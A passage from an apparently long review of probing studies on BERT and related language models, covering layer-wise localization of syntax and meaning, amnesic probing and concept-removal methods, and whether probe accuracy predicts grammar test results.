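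The 600 results make each task's estimate steadier but do not add tasks, and only eight tasks remain once the surface tasks are excluded. The results also include early stages of training, even though the weights in one example took about 15 passes through the data to settle. The task labels are also doubtful, because tense and the number of the subject are arguably grammatical, as Niu and colleagues concede. A failure to separate these tasks from syntax may therefore be weak evidence about BERT. None of the ten tasks is one of Tenney's, so the GridLoc results do not show that coreference and part-of-speech tagging draw on the same layers.

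The layer weights also varied between runs. In the task of detecting swapped words, the standard deviation of the top layer across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

The weights on words were steadier. In almost every sentence, GridLoc favored the same word at every layer, and the choice was usually obvious: the verb for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, the conjunction for swapped clauses. Tree depth was the exception. Prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.19 on average, verbs at 5.03 and nouns at 7.33, so the probe drew on different parts of speech at different layers, even though they belong to the same stage of the pipeline. The word weights mainly identify the words that carry the answer, so they don't replace an account of the layers.

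This analysis uses the attention weights that GridLoc gives to words and layers as a guide to where information is. Niu and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that such weights generally reflect importance and avoid overfitting because training does not optimize them directly. But training still adjusts them along with the rest of the probe, and a weight can be large for reasons unrelated to information. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, give an example from XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns by predicting words in shuffled order. Its layer 0 vectors are far shorter than those of later layers, so a probe's weight for layer 0 may be large only because it compensates for the difference in length. This problem affects both GridLoc and Tenney's center of gravity, but it is smaller in BERT, whose vectors vary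 much less in length.

### Where new information appears

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a pipeline stage belongs where information first appears, however long later layers keep it. They adapted conditional probing to compare each layer with the one before it. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is a probe's accuracy and $[\ell;\ell-1]$ joins two layers, the gain at layer $\ell$ and its share of all gains are

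$$g_\ell = \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{Acc}([\ell;\ell-1]) - \mathrm{Acc}(\ell-1)\right), \qquad \mathrm{share}_\ell = \frac{g_\ell}{\sum_k g_k}$$

They tested seven BERT models with 12 layers, each trained on one language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish or Turkish. They compared two pairs of tasks with an expected order. For tagging, words with their most frequent tag should be easier than words with a rarer one. For parsing, a word's parent in the dependency tree should be easier to find than its grandparent, the parent's own parent. The averages over the seven models were:

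| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of gains in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Rarer tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The layers with the highest accuracy follow the expected order, but those with the largest gain do not. Rarer tags, which require more context, gain most as soon as context becomes available. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the features that contribute most to these tasks may be "surprisingly shallow".

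The order also varied between models. Layer 1 supplied 46% of the gain for rarer tags in the English model but 3% in the Turkish one. In five models, the first three layers supplied a larger share of the gain for parents than for grandparents, but in the Czech and Hebrew models they supplied a smaller share. These differences may not come from the languages, because the models also had different training data and procedures.

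The study does not compare syntax with meaning, so it cannot rule out a broad progression from one to the other. The metric also assumes that information builds up from layer to layer. Transformers such as BERT have direct connections that carry vectors past a layer's computations, so information could become less readable and then reappear. The metric would then count it as new again.

### Replications in BERT and its relatives

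The broad order has nevertheless reappeared in several tests. Tenney's team found each task at about the same relative depth in BERT-base as in BERT-large. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, used edge probing on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They found roughly the same progression in both models across tagging, parsing, named entities and coreference, though the multilingual model's weights peaked earlier.

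Their closer look at part-of-speech tagging found differences between word classes that a single layer number hides. All 26 single-layer probes agreed on the correct tag for 85% of the test words. Among the rest, accuracy on pronouns, determiners and other closed classes improved up to about layer 6 and then held steady. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer than accuracy on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers.

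Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, did not train a probe. They masked 55,590 tokens in English web reviews, one at a time, and passed each layer's vectors directly to the part of BERT-base that normally predicts words from the top layer. At each layer they checked whether the predicted word was the original one, or at least had the same part of speech.

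Aoyama and Schneider found an expected layer of 3.68 for predicting a word with the matching part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the exact word. They interpret this as support for early syntax and more widely distributed semantics. Their method avoids the concern that a probe had learned the task by itself, but not the objection that a higher expected layer may only reflect gains spread across many layers. Equal gains across all 12 layers would give an expected layer of 6.5, and exact matches did rise almost linearly with depth. Predicting the exact word also requires grammar, so it does not test meaning alone.

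The type of word made a larger difference than the type of match. For part of speech alone, the expected layer ranged from 1.80 for particles, such as the "to" in "to go", to 6.68 for proper nouns. Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge another limitation. BERT's training prepares only the top layer for prediction, so a lower layer may hold information that the prediction step cannot use.

Where linguistic information sits depends on how a model learns, so the layer numbers from BERT do not carry over to other models, even if some of the order does. Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT-base with XLNet and ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learns to detect replaced words. They probed each layer separately and measured how compactly a probe could encode the labels, counting both its errors and the effort of learning. Linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and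 in deeper layers in ELECTRA. They suggest that the upper layers of BERT and XLNet must shift back toward specific words, while ELECTRA benefits from keeping context until the end.

### Evidence from larger models

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. At each layer they measured how closely the neighbors of paired sentences matched among the other sentences, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical nearest neighbors).

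Similarity between sentences with the same syntax exceeded 0.7 at every layer when the vectors preserved word order. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. Acevedo and colleagues say they "partially confirm" the pipeline. Meaning emerges later than syntax but does not simply replace it, since syntax remains prominent throughout. Two smaller models gave broadly similar results.

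Part of this contrast comes from the design. Paraphrases use different words in different positions, so they should look dissimilar in the early layers, while matched part-of-speech sequences are largely visible from the words themselves. The study also treats syntax and meaning each as a single category, so it does not show whether semantic roles precede coreference.

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), Liu, Srinivasan and Penn looked for organization in the vectors without training a probe. Penn had also co-written the 2022 critique with Niu. The 2026 paper calls a token a magnet if the angles between its vector and the other vectors in the text predict those vectors' lengths. Vectors that point in a similar direction to the magnet's are short if the magnet is repelling and long if it is attracting. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models, repelling magnets were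 mostly function words such as "the" and "was", but this pattern weakened in deeper layers.

They then fine-tuned BERT on individual tasks and replaced the magnets' vectors with zeros. The table compares this with removing the same number of random tokens.

| Removal | Tagging accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, repelling magnets | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Layer 1, random tokens | 74.0% | 77.9% |
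| Layer 12, attracting magnets | 90.2% | 69.6% |
| Layer 12, random tokens | 92.9% | 90.4% |

Early magnets matter more for tagging, and late ones for judging whether a text is positive or negative. This agrees with a broad progression from syntax to meaning, but the removals cover only one task of each kind. Tagging needs an answer for every word, including those removed, while sentiment needs only one answer for the whole text. Fine-tuning may also have reorganized the upper layers for the task, so the experiment is not direct evidence about the BERT that Tenney's team probed. The removals have not been repeated on the other four models.

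Most of the wider literature also concerns BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models published up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants, and 69% of the articles tested only English. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was strongest, the middle layers were the most common answer. The review describes a gradual, overlapping change across the layers, without the separate modules of a strict pipeline. Because it covers only syntax, it provides little evidence on the later stages, where the disagreement over spread is greatest.

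## Whether BERT uses what a probe can read

A probe may read a property that the network does not use. Tenney and his colleagues acknowledged this, but their method could not test for it. Later researchers tested for it by training networks on tasks in which a property was useless, or by removing a property from BERT and checking whether its predictions got worse.

### Properties a network does not need

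Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 sentence pairs they selected three subsets: pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense (69,652), pairs whose subjects are both singular (102,452), and pairs whose direct objects are both singular (43,178). Every sentence in a subset has the same tense or number, so that property can't help a network choose the answer. They also trained the same networks on random samples of equal size, in which the property varies.

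A probe with one hidden layer then predicted the property from each network's sentence vectors. Its training and test sentences had different target words, so it could not rely on memorizing them. The table shows the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network, a BiLSTM that averages its word-by-word output. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained, property constant | Random word vectors, property varies | Random, property constant |
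|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe was about equally accurate whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information it detected came from the pretrained word vectors, since its accuracy fell by about 10 to 20 points when the network started from random vectors, though it stayed above chance.

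The rules for selecting sentences agreed with the probing dataset's own labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the subsets probably included some sentences with the wrong tense or number. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could still tell whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, against 50.2% for guessing. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information.

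Ravichander and colleagues tested only BiLSTMs and a simpler network that adds up word vectors, and left transformers to future work. Their results show that high probe accuracy is not enough to establish that a model uses the information, but they do not show that BERT ignores parts of speech or syntax. Their design would also be hard to apply to BERT's original training, because almost any linguistic property can help a little in predicting a missing word.

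### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT-base itself. Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's vectors and measures how the model's own predictions change:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's top-layer vectors.
2. Project out the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project out its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
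4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and measure its accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare.

For a single direction $w$, the projection replaces a vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, $h'$ is (0, 4). Elazar and colleagues count a property as used only if removing it does more damage than removing random directions.

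They began with unmasked text, where BERT can see the word it has to predict. BERT's normal accuracy was 94.12% on the data for the first three properties below and 94.00% on the data for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
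| Coarse parts of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase starts | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase ends | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech harmed BERT's performance far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a linear probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the top layer.

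As a further check, they restored the correct labels to the altered vectors and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%. Removing the dependency labels had evidently removed other information too, which is unsurprising because it deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.085, p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with six properties the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The result also depends on measuring importance by the whole loss in accuracy. Subtracting the loss from random removal moves dependency labels from the most important property to the fourth and raises the rank correlation to about 0.58, which isn't statistically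 significant either. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a single clear case shows that a prediction step can work without a property that a probe reads easily.

Masked text is closer to BERT's training, because BERT must infer the hidden word from its context. BERT normally predicted that word with 56.98% accuracy. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy to 6.01%, while removing random directions cut it to 24.69%. For dependency labels, the targeted and random removals both left accuracy at 4.67%, so by the team's rule this experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses them. It also doesn't show that BERT ignores them, because the procedure had projected out 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, so little information remained to compare.

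The drop in accuracy also varied by type of word. Removing coarse part-of-speech information from masked words reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. Many of the new errors replaced a function word with a content word, such as "and" with "rotate". This suggests that BERT uses part of speech to recognize where a function word belongs, and needs it less when choosing among nouns.

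### The pipeline layer by layer

Elazar and colleagues re-examined the pipeline by removing properties from one layer at a time and letting the later layers run as usual. They used the four properties they could remove without deleting too many directions: coarse parts of speech, named entities, phrase starts and phrase ends.

They first trained new probes on the later layers to see whether the removed property came back. In unmasked text, coarse parts of speech largely came back after removal from any of the first seven layers, with probe accuracy on later layers only 6 to 13 points below normal, compared with 17 to 46 points below after removal from a higher layer. Masked words showed the opposite trend. After removal from layer 2, the later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, while always guessing the most common tag would give 32%. The other properties showed no consistent pattern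 in masked text.

The second experiment measured how removing a property from a layer affected BERT's final word predictions, beyond the effect of random removal. In masked text, coarse parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, though probes read them accurately only in the upper layers. Named entities mattered most at layer 4, phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6. In unmasked text, the largest losses for both parts of speech and named entities came at layer 11 (41.0 and 31.1 points). Removing a property from some layers improved the predictions.

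Elazar and colleagues conclude that their results partly contradict Tenney's. They compare their results on unmasked text, which Tenney's team also probed, and find that parts of speech matter most in the upper layers rather than the lower ones. They say the two studies agree on named entities, because the last layers matter most for them. This is doubtful, since Tenney's expected layer for named entities was only 4.64 out of 24.

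The two results on parts of speech also conflict less than they appear to, and could both be true of the same network. Later layers can restore information removed earlier, as the first experiment showed, but only one layer remains after layer 11. The peak at layer 11 may therefore mark where BERT can no longer recover the information, while Tenney's expected layer reflects where a probe can first read it.

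The masked results fit the pipeline somewhat better because parts of speech come first, though named entities come before phrase boundaries. Neither set of results covers semantic roles or coreference, so neither can show whether BERT progresses from syntax to meaning or whether later tasks are merely more spread out, as Niu and colleagues argue.

### What the removal leaves and what it takes

Amnesic probing deletes only what a linear probe can read, so a property may survive in a nonlinear form that later layers can use. The test would then understate the property's importance. It can also overstate a property's importance, because a probe may rely on anything that correlates with the label. For example, Elazar and colleagues note that a word's position in the sentence correlates with its syntactic role. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal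 and Detection*, analyze this weakness and prove that this kind of removal can fail.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both errors on BERT by intervening on whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They trained separate probes to check whether an intervention had changed the subject's number and left another noun's number alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the iterative method that Elazar's team used scored 0.33 for removing the subject's number from the top layer and 0.78 for leaving the other noun's unchanged. A related method, which uses the same directions to switch singular and plural, scored 1.00 for changing the subject's number and 0.72 for leaving the other noun's unchanged.

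The low score for removal may be partly an artifact. A perfect removal should make the checking probe give singular and plural equal probability, but the probe's training data included no vectors without grammatical number, and no English sentence corresponds to such a vector. Canby and colleagues see this as a problem with the idea of removal itself.

They also found that nonlinear interventions were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear intervention that switches number was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. If the lower layers also encode other properties nonlinearly, linear removal would make those layers look less important than they are. This is another reason for caution about the peak at layer 11.

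### More precise removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test with methods that delete far fewer directions. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vector of the words with a given label and the average vector of all other words. It does this once per label, so it removes 45 directions for fine parts of speech instead of several hundred. The other method, LEACE, comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), who prove that it prevents every linear probe from detecting a property while changing the vectors as little as possible.

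Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing equally many random directions.

| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine parts of speech, unmasked | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Dependency labels, unmasked | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech, masked | 13.9 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 56.7 | 37.6 / 56.6 |
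| Dependency labels, masked | 17.0 / 9.2 | 44.6 / 56.7 | 48.2 / 56.5 |

The original result for fine parts of speech did not replicate. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing fine part-of-speech information. They attribute the difference to random factors such as starting weights, which affect how many rounds the method needs. The method removed 765 directions in their unmasked test, compared with 585 in Elazar's.

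With the precise methods, removing fine parts of speech from unmasked text lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points instead of about 80, but random removal now has almost no effect. Removing dependency labels from masked text also lowers accuracy, by 8 to 12 points more than random removal does. Elazar's team had therefore overestimated how much BERT depends on these properties, but the evidence that it uses them is now better. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back in the unmasked test, accuracy recovered to almost 97% for both properties.

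Random removal is a lenient comparison here. Deleting 45 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT, but the directions that separate nouns from verbs may also carry much other information about words. Elazar and colleagues had tried a stricter comparison with the original method, removing the directions that a probe learned on a control task. This did more damage than random removal but less than removing the real property. They considered it a poor control because it deletes word identity, which BERT needs to predict words.

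The 2025 results also come from single runs and do not include the layer-by-layer experiments, which still rely on the original method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not test precise removal on named entities or phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. They expected little from either, saying that the original method had given no clear results there, but for named entities that method had produced a loss 9.4 points larger than random removal did.

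### A property the task requires

Word prediction is a loose test of whether BERT uses a property, because BERT can often guess a word without it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a task that cannot be solved without knowing grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", BERT must know that "boy" is singular to prefer "goes" to "go". Removing number from the representation of the subject noun impaired this choice only up to layer 8, while removing it from that of the masked verb impaired the choice only after layer 9. BERT therefore passes number from the noun to the verb before the top layers.

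Much of that information reaches the verb through other words. Blocking the verb's direct access to the noun reduced accuracy by about 10 points, while blocking every word's access to it reduced accuracy by up to 40 points. Removing the directions that encode number in nouns had almost no effect on verbs, and vice versa, which also suggests that the removal did not simply damage BERT in general.

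Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, altered BERT's information about where relative clauses begin and end. BERT's choice of singular or plural verbs then changed as English grammar predicts. These experiments are good evidence that BERT uses some of the syntax that probes find, but they test subject-verb agreement, not the order of the pipeline's stages.

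### Probe accuracy and grammar tests

If probes measured the syntax that models use, models with higher probe scores might also do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which included BERT's relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA but not BERT itself. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the links of each sentence's dependency tree. The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

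None of the three probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The best one explained about 5% of the variation between models (p = 0.117). Its reported slope implies that a model scoring 10 points higher on the probe would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average (95% interval roughly −0.4 to 3.0). The data exclude a strong relationship but not a modest one.

Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, anaphor agreement (such as matching "herself" to a female noun), had a significant relationship with any of the probes, and only with two of them. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this is a coincidence, because a comparison probe trained on a non-syntactic task also predicted one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

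They then looked at individual sentences. In three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success or failure at finding the link most relevant to the grammatical choice matched the model's success or failure on the item only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. That is about what chance would give if each succeeded half the time. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the items they passed.

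Grammar tests can also miss information that a probe finds. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares sentence probabilities with probes for grammaticality itself. Probabilities separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better overall, but the probes did better on some BLiMP sets in nearly all the models. A low BLiMP score therefore does not show that a model lacks the information.

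Agarwal and colleagues show that a probe's score for whole dependency trees poorly predicts which models, or which sentences, will pass a grammar test. They did not alter any model's vectors, so their results do not show whether a given model uses its syntactic information.
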